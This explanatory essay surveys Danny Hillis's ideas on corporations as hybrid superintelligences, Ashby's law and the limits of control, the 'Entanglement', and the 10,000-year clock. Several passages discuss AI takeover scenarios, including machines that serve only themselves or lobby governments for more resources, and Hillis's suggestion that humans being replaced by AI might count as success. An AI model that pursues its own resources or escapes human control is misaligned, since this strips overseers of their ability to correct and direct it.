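### Whose goals will the machines serve?

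Hillis expected that people would soon be able to build superintelligences without human parts. In the 2019 chapter he describes four futures, which differ in whose goals those machines would serve.

States might control powerful AIs. American and Chinese AIs would then compete for resources on behalf of their governments, and would also influence those governments to get more resources for themselves. Hillis found this plausible but said it was "not our current course", because for-profit corporations controlled the most powerful AI. If corporations stayed in charge and kept the machines' goals aligned with their own, he expected the corporations to become more powerful and autonomous than states.

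The machines might also serve only themselves. Hillis thought they would then see humans as minor annoyances, like ants at a picnic, or as useful tools. He thought corporations and states would have more to fear, because they would be serious rivals to the machines. He said this future was the hardest to imagine, and that the humanoid robots of science fiction were the least likely form of it. In the last of his futures, the machines work for humanity as a whole. They give ordinary people the knowledge and processing power that only large organisations have now, which helps restore the balance between citizen and state. He called this future "both exciting and plausible".

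The four futures can overlap. A company could build an AI to serve its own goals and fail to align it, and a government could then seize it. In Hillis's corporate future, individuals lose power even though the machines do what their makers want. People often overlook this possibility when they discuss alignment, because they consider only whether a machine does what its makers want.

### What Ashby's law rules out

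In *Emergences* Hillis gave a mathematical argument that no individual can control a hybrid superintelligence. It is based on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). As Hillis put it, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. The head of Google has far fewer states than Google, so Hillis concluded that Google is, "by definition", beyond that person's control.

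The law is about a regulator meant to hold something steady against disturbances. Variety means the number of different possibilities. Suppose that whenever the regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. Each outcome can then follow from at most one disturbance per response. With 4 responses, each outcome can follow from at most 4 disturbances, so 16 disturbances must produce at least 16 / 4 = 4 outcomes.

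Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula, where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

K is buffering, meaning anything that passively absorbs disturbances, such as a thick wall. With no buffering and base-2 logarithms, the example gives 4 − 2 = 2, which again means 2² = 4 outcomes. The regulator would need 16 responses to hold the outcome perfectly steady.

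The example of a helmsman steering a ship, which Hillis's chapter uses as the standard picture of cybernetics, can show how much control this leaves. Suppose currents push the ship off course by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, and the helmsman has only four possible corrections, each subtracting a fixed number of degrees.

| Corrections available (degrees) | Possible errors after the best correction (degrees) |
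| --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 8, 12 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Both sets leave four outcomes, the fewest the law allows. But with the first set, the ship can end up 12 degrees off course, while with the second it is never more than 3 degrees off. If 3 degrees is close enough to reach port, the second helmsman has enough control for the voyage.

So the law rules out complete control by a regulator with too few responses, but it allows partial control, which can be very good. A chief executive doesn't need to follow every email in the company to close one of its offices. Hillis had said nearly as much in his chapter, published earlier the same year. There he describes cybernetics as the study of how the weak can control the strong, applies the law to controlling a system "completely", and adds that a controller needs to model only the states that matter to its goals. His spoken version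 leaves out these conditions, and the conclusion about Google depends on that omission.

The law does support a more modest claim, that shareholders who can only buy, sell and vote have very few responses to a company that can change in thousands of ways. They could get more control by gaining more options or by making the company simpler. A government agency can also add variety by hiring inspectors, but by Hillis's definition the agency is another hybrid superintelligence that somebody has to control.

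### "Is that any different?"

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was at the 2019 meeting, accepted that organisations are superhuman agents with goals of their own. She said that David Runciman, a Cambridge politics scholar, had made the same argument about corporations and states. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, which summarises a review of Runciman's book on the subject, reports that he compares the state to a general AI and corporations to narrow ones. Gopnik objected that if such agents have existed since industrialisation, people can examine their effects. On average, humans got healthier and had fewer accidents, so she saw no principle that would make a corporation's goals conflict with human goals.

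Hillis replied that technology was shifting the balance of power. He said Google can set a policy and check that everybody follows it, which the East India Company couldn't do. Gopnik said Josiah Wedgwood's pottery factories did exactly this in the 1780s, and Hillis answered that they couldn't do it very effectively. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already pointed out that the East India Company had its own information technology. It taught people to write and do arithmetic in a uniform way so it could replace any clerk with another.

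Gopnik then asked what was special about the present. Before the telegraph, she said, no message had travelled faster than a horse, and nothing happening now looked as dramatic to her as that change. Hillis realized they disagreed because by "now" he meant the whole period since the railways and the telegraph, when people built a system for communicating symbols and policies that no human mind could follow. He saw computers and AI as the same development, growing exponentially.

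This answers the objection about timing but weakens the warning, because if the transition began with the telegraph, the greatest improvement in human health on record happened during it. The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that life expectancy, nutrition and height had declined in England between 1730 and 1850 as factories took people from the countryside. He was probably wrong about life expectancy. Historians' reconstructions from parish registers show that it rose over the period as a whole, though industrial towns were deadly. The later improvement doesn't show that companies' goals were harmless, because some of it came from factory laws and public sewers, which governments had to impose or pay for.

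Hillis was less gloomy than this exchange makes him sound. He asked whether a cell is better off as part of a body it can't perceive, and said there are gains and losses but cells generally benefit. They had to give up reproducing on their own. "That's a lot," said the physicist Frank Wilczek. The comparison is also a strange source of comfort, because bodies discard cells all the time and people would object to being discarded.

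The best reply to Gopnik came from the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who argued that a company may have the same aim as its predecessors but be much better at achieving it. If the aim is slightly wrong, such as getting people to look at a screen for as long as possible, the company does little harm until it gets good at pursuing it. Even if Wedgwood and Google had equally flawed goals, Google would be more dangerous because it is better at achieving them.

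### Slow minds made of people

People who worry about superintelligent AI have mostly disliked the comparison with corporations. The most detailed objections are in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Arbital was a reference site, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its pages on alignment.

Arbital grants that a company is superhuman at work that can be divided into many parts. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done no better than to pick its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team that anyone in the world could join. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from the introductory site AISafety.info, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and that no number of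 programmers could write an operating system in a minute.

This is Amdahl's law again, with employees as the processors. A company has the least advantage over an individual on work that one person has to do step by step. Hillis's two answers to Amdahl only partly help here. Companies do take on bigger problems than individuals, and brains are made of slow parts too. But employees share information by talking in meetings, which is very slow compared with the constant exchange of signals between neurons.

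Arbital lists other differences. A company can't redesign the brains of its staff, whereas an AI might improve its own basic algorithms. An AI could also run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and it could think much faster than anyone trying to stop it. Even a ruthless company consists of people who don't want to die or go to prison, and it operates among governments, rivals and customers who think as fast as it does. Companies also often pursue their goals badly. Arbital describes them as strategically dumber than their smartest employee, in which case "superintelligence" overstates their ability.

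The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized a different use of the analogy, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepts that corporations and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers" and will probably share some faults. For example, Facebook's staff know that people value offline friendships, but Facebook has no incentive to act on this. But he rejects the idea that the resemblance makes fear of AI absurd, noting that fusion plants resemble stars and nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion plants.

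That criticism only partly applies to Hillis, who had written in 2015 that the machines would be powerful enough to hurt people. He did call worry about superintelligent AI "hypothetical handwringing", but he also said that it might take over some day. The problem is his proposal to deal with corporations before AI. Societies control companies largely through the people inside them, for example by fining directors, protecting whistleblowers, or threatening executives with prison. None of this would work on a machine with nobody inside, so even a complete solution for corporations might not teach people much about controlling AI.

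The analogy is strongest for companies that combine people and machines. Arbital's objections apply to a company whose thinking is done almost entirely by people, but Hillis was describing companies that would hand more and more of it to machines. A company that runs on AI agents can work faster than human staff could, copy its best worker, and replace the whole workforce with an improved version. It also loses employees who might refuse an order, and so the differences that make corporations safer than AI begin to disappear.

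### Have corporations outgrown the state?

At the end of the 2019 meeting, Hillis said that the chance to tax corporations had passed and that their emergent goals now controlled the world. Earlier in the talk, he had explained that corporations gained this power by learning to "hack" governments, which were designed to deal with people. A company can follow the details of every bill in Congress, which no individual can, so governments respond more and more to corporations.

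This goes further than his chapter, where he says states still hold much of the ultimate power. They claim a monopoly on force, and corporations still largely rely on them to settle disputes. The chapter's position is easier to defend, because a company that had outgrown the state wouldn't need to lobby it. Lobbying threatens the public's influence over the state, and a state can stay very powerful while serving corporations better than citizens.

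AT&T, which once ran most of the US telephone system, shows how much a government can do when it chooses to. Wilczek told the meeting that the law had required the company to keep its profits at a certain level, so it spent a lot on research. The Justice Department's antitrust case then led to the company's break-up in 1984. The officials who limited AT&T's profits were trying to control only one number, so they didn't have to match the company's complexity, which Hillis's spoken version of Ashby's law would require. But the limit gave them little say over what the company's laboratories worked on.

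## What is the Entanglement, and why does its author build a 10,000-year clock?

Hillis sees the growth of corporations as part of a larger change. People now depend on things they built but can't fully understand or control, and he thinks this is erasing the difference between the natural and the artificial. He calls the present age the Entanglement. For more than thirty years he has also been working on a giant mechanical clock that, by contrast, a visitor should be able to understand just by looking at it.

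### How a computer finds out the time

Hillis set out the idea in *The Dawn of the Entanglement* (2010), his answer to an Edge question about how the internet was changing the way people think. The writer Tom Wolfe had said that the internet only speeds up finding and spreading information. Hillis compared this view to that of early electricity customers who thought they were buying lighting. He thought the bigger change was that complicated systems could now work together and adapt to each other, so networks of people and machines were making decisions that individuals used to make.

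One of his examples is how a computer finds out the time. On early computers, the operator often typed it in and the machine then counted the ticks of an internal clock. Programmers understood exactly how this worked. A modern program calls a library routine, which calls the operating system, which uses the Network Time Protocol to get the time from other computers. Hillis wrote that the protocol would take a long time to explain and that even a programmer had no reason to learn it.

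Its central idea is actually quite short. A computer notes the time on its own clock when it sends a request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4). The server notes the time on its clock when the request arrives (T2) and when it replies (T3). If the message takes equally long in each direction, the computer's clock is slow by

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

Suppose the clock is 100 milliseconds slow, each trip takes 20 milliseconds, and the server needs 5 to reply. The four readings are 0, 120, 125 and 45, so the calculated offset is (120 + 80) / 2 = 100, which is correct. If the trips take 30 and 10 milliseconds instead, the calculated offset is 110. The full protocol does much more, such as comparing several servers, but engineers have published all of it. Most programmers don't understand it because they don't need to, but they could learn it.

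Hillis's stronger point is that when such systems combine, nobody can say how they will all behave together, even if each team understands its own. A program that directs delivery trucks needs maps, traffic reports and stock levels from other systems, and still other systems use its output to pay drivers and schedule repairs. All of these systems keep changing, and airlines, hospitals, pipelines and stock traders rely on similar ones. Hillis mentions that the failure of a single internet router in Salt Lake City grounded flights. He wrote that people created this combined system but "did not exactly design it".

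### The "final blow"

He turned this into a theory of history in *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, the 2016 essay that also discusses the evolved walking machines. It first appeared in the *Journal of Design and Science* and is now on the Long Now Foundation's website. He argues that during the Enlightenment people learned that nature follows laws, and that anyone who understands them can predict and control what happens. The laws that explained the motions of the planets also let people build pendulum clocks, and people came to measure time by machines instead of the sky.

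Hillis calls computers the cathedrals of the Enlightenment, because a computer carries out exactly the chain of causes and effects that its programmer lays down. But programmers also used computers to run algorithms whose behaviour they couldn't predict, and this was the first break with the Enlightenment. The second came when institutions grew more powerful than individuals and acquired goals of their own. People began to bargain with their creations, as they once had with nature.

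Hillis expected the "final blow" to come when people give machines the power to learn, adapt, create and evolve, because the machines will then be able to surpass people. He expected the same uneasy balance of power that people already have with institutions, and expected people to try to build in checks and balances, as they have with institutions. The essay puts the blow in the future, although it also traces the Entanglement back to SNARC, a learning machine that Minsky built in 1951, so the blow presumably depends on how much the machines can learn.

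In the essay, Hillis uses the phrase "input without control" to describe design by simulated evolution, where people choose the candidates they like or adjust the settings, and the computer produces the designs. He says a motorcycle frame made this way will look more like a pelvic bone than a bicycle frame. He also admires the designer Neri Oxman's *Silk Pavilion*, for which 6,500 silkworms spun silk over a mesh that a robot had wired. People who try to get a particular picture from an AI image generator also have input without control.

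In *Age of Enlightenment versus Age of Entanglement*, recorded in October 2016, he compares this to the way a farmer can get plants to do roughly what he wants without understanding how they do it. The main weakness of the comparison is that a machine that surpasses its makers might form a picture of them and plan around them, which plants don't do. Farmers also owe much of their present harvest to chemists and geneticists who studied how plants and soil work.

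Hillis ends by saying that people should both fear this change and embrace it. People will use the new powers for good and evil, and will make mistakes even when they mean well, as they have since the first cooking fire burned down a forest, but he says this doesn't excuse anyone from choosing wisely. The advice is reasonable, but the essay doesn't help anyone decide which machines to build or how much control is enough.

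### Has analysis stopped working?

In another recording from 2016, *The Entanglement needs a different paradigm*, Hillis says that understanding something in order to control it "only works for very simple systems". Engineers could land a rocket on the Moon using Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. He doubts anyone will ever understand the climate that way, though he thinks people can learn to nudge it.

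Climate science is a poor example for him. Climate models divide the air and oceans into a huge number of cells and apply physical laws such as F = ma to each. Physicists can calculate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 extra watts of heat per square metre. They are much less sure how far that would eventually warm the planet, with a likely range of about 2.5 to 4 °C, partly because clouds are hard to model. They understand some parts of the climate well and others badly, and from the parts they understand, everyone else can tell which way to nudge it. In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, the philosopher Bratton (2025) calls the concept of climate change an accomplishment of computing, because nobody could have detected it without sensors, ice cores and supercomputer simulations. On this view, computers extended the Enlightenment to a system too large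 for any person to hold in mind.

The essay also nearly equates being unpredictable with being beyond understanding. Hillis writes that the mathematics of strange attractors governs the new age. A strange attractor is a pattern traced by a system that follows exact rules but that nobody can predict for long. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the most famous one in 1963 in three short equations. Mathematicians understand those equations very well, including why long forecasts fail. Hillis uses the phrase as an image, without the mathematics, as he does when he says that the age's geometry is fractal and that its music is Brian Eno's and not Mozart's.

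His history is also selective. He contrasts the 55 men who wrote the US Constitution in one room with the crowd that writes Wikipedia, an encyclopedia too large for any contributor to read. But the Enlightenment also had a big collaborative encyclopedia, Diderot's, with more than a hundred contributors. And his remedy for learning machines is checks and balances, which those 55 men wrote into the Constitution because they didn't trust the institutions they were creating.

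Hillis told Ferriss in 2024 that he doesn't believe in cause and effect. People read F = ma as a force causing a mass to accelerate, but the equation works equally well as m = F/a, and nobody says force and acceleration cause mass. He thinks causes are stories people find useful. The philosopher David Hume argued in the mid-eighteenth century that causation is a habit of the mind, so this doubt is itself a product of the Enlightenment.

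Hillis's own engineering suggests that he hasn't given up on analysis either. He told Thiel that nobody is really in charge of the internet's design and that people now relate to it as they would to a natural object. But when he wanted to make it more secure, he brought together some of its early builders and asked how they would have designed it if they had known what they know now. The result was zero-trust packet routing, in which every packet of data carries proof that it is allowed to go where it is going.

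All this fits a more modest claim than the one in the essay's title. Engineers still take things apart to understand them, as researchers do when they label the neurons in language models, but the things they work on are now harder to understand, and they often have to act before they have finished studying them.

### Modesty and its limits

Kevin Kelly, whose book *Out of Control* had influenced Hillis, objected in the Ferriss interview that nature and technology have always been entangled and people are only now noticing. Hillis replied that this century, give or take another, is special because people had never before built things more complicated than they could understand. But he had just mentioned that brewers followed beer recipes without knowing why they worked. For thousands of years, people have made things they didn't understand. The new development seems to be that this now happens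 with machines that engineers designed.

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman adopted Hillis's term in his 2016 book *Overcomplicated*. In Connecticut Public's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, the philosopher Alva Noë reports that Arbesman's examples include medical equipment that gave lethal doses of radiation while "correctly functioning", software that upset financial markets, and Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. Arbesman recommends returning to the intellectual modesty of an earlier time and better understanding where the complexity comes from. Noë finds it plausible that the Entanglement has arrived, but asks whether modesty would be enough.

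It probably isn't. In the best-known radiation case, the Therac-25 machine of the 1980s, investigators traced the overdoses to specific programming errors and to the maker's decision to leave out safety locks that earlier models had. A more modest maker might have kept the locks, but investigators still needed analysis to find the errors.

Noë also contrasted the Entanglement with the singularity, the supposed point at which self-accelerating technology makes the future impossible to predict. He wrote that the trouble in the Entanglement is that people are less clever than they think, not that machines are too clever. Hillis had started out with the singularity.

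### The shrinking future

In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), Hillis pointed out that when he was a child, people talked about what would happen in the year 2000, and at the end of the century they still did. The future had been "shrinking by one year per year" for his whole life. He thought people had stopped thinking about the future because they realised it would be too different for normal planning to work.

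He blamed the speed of technology, which feeds on itself because fast computers help people design faster ones. The first step in the history of life had taken a billion years and the next a hundred million, he said, and by 1995 things were changing in decades. If every stage takes a tenth as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time:

1,000,000,000 + 100,000,000 + 10,000,000 + … ≈ 1,111,111,111 years

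That is roughly how a singularity arises in mathematics, but it soon fails as a forecast. If a ten-year stage had begun in 1995, all the later stages together would have taken about 1.1 years, so the whole series would have ended in 2006. Hillis never proposed such an exact rule. He predicted only that something incomprehensible would happen over the next few decades, perhaps intelligent machines or a global organism joined by telecommunications, and he found this "both frightening and exciting". By 2010 he was describing a world that people already couldn't understand, and it had arrived without a sudden break.

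The clock is his answer to the shrinking future. He conceived it in 1989, and in 1995 *Wired*, which Kelly edited, published his proposal for a clock that would tick once a year and send out a cuckoo every thousand years. Stewart Brand, the writer who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, decided to help him build it, and their organisation became the Long Now Foundation in 1996. The Science Museum's *the clock of the long now* traces the 10,000 years to the futurist Peter Schwartz, who suggested looking as far into the future as the start of settled farming, in about 8000 BCE, is in the past.

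Hillis wants the 10,000-year clock to make people think about the future, not to predict it. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024), he says that the pyramids make people think about the distant past and that there is no such symbol for the future. Science fiction shows particular futures, whereas he wants the clock to leave people room to imagine their own.

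### A machine that explains itself

Hillis worked out five principles for the design, which Long Now lists on its page about the clock:

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Longevity | The clock shows the correct time for 10,000 years |
| Maintainability | It needs little maintenance, and Bronze Age technology is enough |
| Transparency | A person can work out how it operates by close inspection |
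| Evolvability | Later generations can improve it |
| Scalability | The same design works at any size from a table-top model to a monument |

The clock differs most from the machines in the essay in its transparency. Like a computer, it has to correct its own drift against something more reliable. A computer gets the time from a server through several layers of software. The clock uses sunlight, in a process a visitor could follow at every step by eye. At noon, sunlight comes down the shaft and heats a chamber of air, which moves a graphite cylinder and resets the mechanism. Noon by the sun can differ from noon by the clock by about 15 minutes, depending on the time of year, so a specially shaped piece of metal called a cam corrects for the difference.

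A mechanical computer made of slow-turning wheels picks a new order for the clock's ten chime bells each day. Ten bells can ring in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, enough for one a day for about 9,935 years.

Hillis's reason is practical: he wants someone far in the future to be able to look at a broken part, see what it does and fix it. An opaque machine is safe to rely on only while its maintainers or their successors are still around. Under evolvability, the rules are to separate functions and provide simple interfaces. In 1995 Hillis had rejected this method of boxes for building a mind, but he seems to think that engineers should still use it when they want other people to understand the result.

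The clock doesn't fully meet its own standard. Its bearings are engineered ceramic, and it also contains titanium, sapphire and marine-grade steel. A Bronze Age smith might see what a bearing does but couldn't make another. Hillis's main defence is that the parts should rarely need replacing.

Long Now's page describes people as a bigger danger to the clock than corrosion, because they scrap what they think is unimportant and eventually destroy what becomes a symbol. Hillis told Ferriss that his years at Disney led him to change the design for this reason. In the original design, the clock always showed the time, but he came to think nobody would care about a clock that ran regardless of them. Now the dials show when the last visitor came, and a new visitor has to wind them forward to the present.

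As of September 2026, Long Now described the clock on its page as "still being assembled". It stands in a 500-foot shaft inside a mountain in West Texas. The mountain belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who is paying for the clock. Workers began assembling the large parts underground in 2018. That year, GeekWire's *10,000 Year Clock construction* reported a team of about 20 engineers and fabricators. The bells first rang in 2022. In February 2024 Hillis expected the clock to be fully operational "in the next few years", but there were no arrangements yet for visits. Long Now doesn't own the clock and won't maintain it.

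### Frightening, but likely to help

Hillis told Thiel in 2016 that the most interesting prospect in AI, and the "most legitimately frightening", was machines that learn to improve themselves by building new structures and learning how to learn better, without staying inside a framework that people set up. The speed of human understanding would then no longer limit progress. In the same interview he also made fun of hand-wringing about "AI overlords", having seen three cycles of excitement followed by the discovery that intelligence was harder than people had thought. The two remarks are compatible, because AI could take longer to develop than people expect and still be dangerous.

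By December 2024 he put AI first among his worries. He told Ferriss that it was an existential risk "for humans as we know them", but that it was more likely to help people deal with climate change, epidemics and the threat of nuclear war.

The words "as we know them" matter because Hillis describes present-day humans as halfway between monkeys and what they will become, and says he is excited about what comes next. He also suggests that what is good about humans might survive in AIs. Most people who worry about existential risk would consider the replacement of humanity by machines the disaster they fear, but Hillis might consider some versions of it a success. He raised this problem himself in 2016, when he asked in whose eyes a smarter successor would be better.

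Hillis calls himself a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist. As a child he practised hiding under his desk from atomic bombs and knew people who died of smallpox, a disease that no longer exists. He thinks bad things happen fast and make the news, while slow improvements like the decline of hunger go unreported. People also find it easier to imagine problems than solutions. In the early days of mobile phones, he told friends they would one day carry one, and all of them said they would never want it.

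### Does a longer view justify the optimism?

These are good reasons to think that people underrate past progress, but weaker reasons to think it will continue, as Hillis partly admits. He told Thiel that "only optimism" made him believe in positive progress and that he saw no guarantee that something smarter would be better. He hopes that history bends towards justice because things in tune with the truth last longer. His fable of the apes gives little support to that hope, since the songs in it spread whether or not they are true.

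Taking a longer view can also make the outlook worse. Hillis describes progress as two steps forward and one step back, but a species can't come back from extinction. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. The chance of surviving the clock's 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to average about 1 in 14,400. A real risk would vary from year to year, and Hillis may think it will fall as people get wiser, but the past can't show that it will, because nobody would be around to look back on a history that had ended in extinction.

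Long Now openly states the assumption on its page, writing that the clock measures out a future as long as civilisation's past and so treats civilisation as being in the middle of its journey, "an implicit statement of optimism". The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 that something seen at a random moment in its existence has an even chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. This could support the assumption, but Hillis can't easily use it because he believes that the present is a very unusual moment.

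So the 10,000-year view assumes the optimism more than it justifies it, but it may still motivate people. Hillis says people tell him the clock made them take such a long future seriously for the first time, and someone who expects descendants to exist has more reason to protect them. But the danger he fears most works on a shorter timescale. He wrote that to a 10,000-year clock "a moment is several years", and machines that improve themselves could change a great deal in that time.

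### AI at the Long Now Foundation

The foundation includes AI in its programme but doesn't seem to have taken a position on the risks of AI. In his talk there in January 2025, Bratton criticised much of the discussion of alignment for assuming a naive view of human values, and joked about whether anyone who had met humans would want AI to copy them. He thought people should also adjust to what AI teaches them, and called the idea that intelligence doesn't peak with humans "the happiest news possible". In an essay for the foundation, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2025) argued that AI is really intelligent and that life and technology form a single living system, an idea close to Hillis's Entanglement. He conceded that no AI had yet extended human knowledge on its own, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that out of date.

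Both men express their own views, and other parts of the programme have nothing to do with AI. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes an artwork in Oslo that collects manuscripts and keeps them secret until 2114. The novelist Amitav Ghosh handed over one called "Letter to My Grandson", hoping his grandson, who will be 89 by then, will get to read it.
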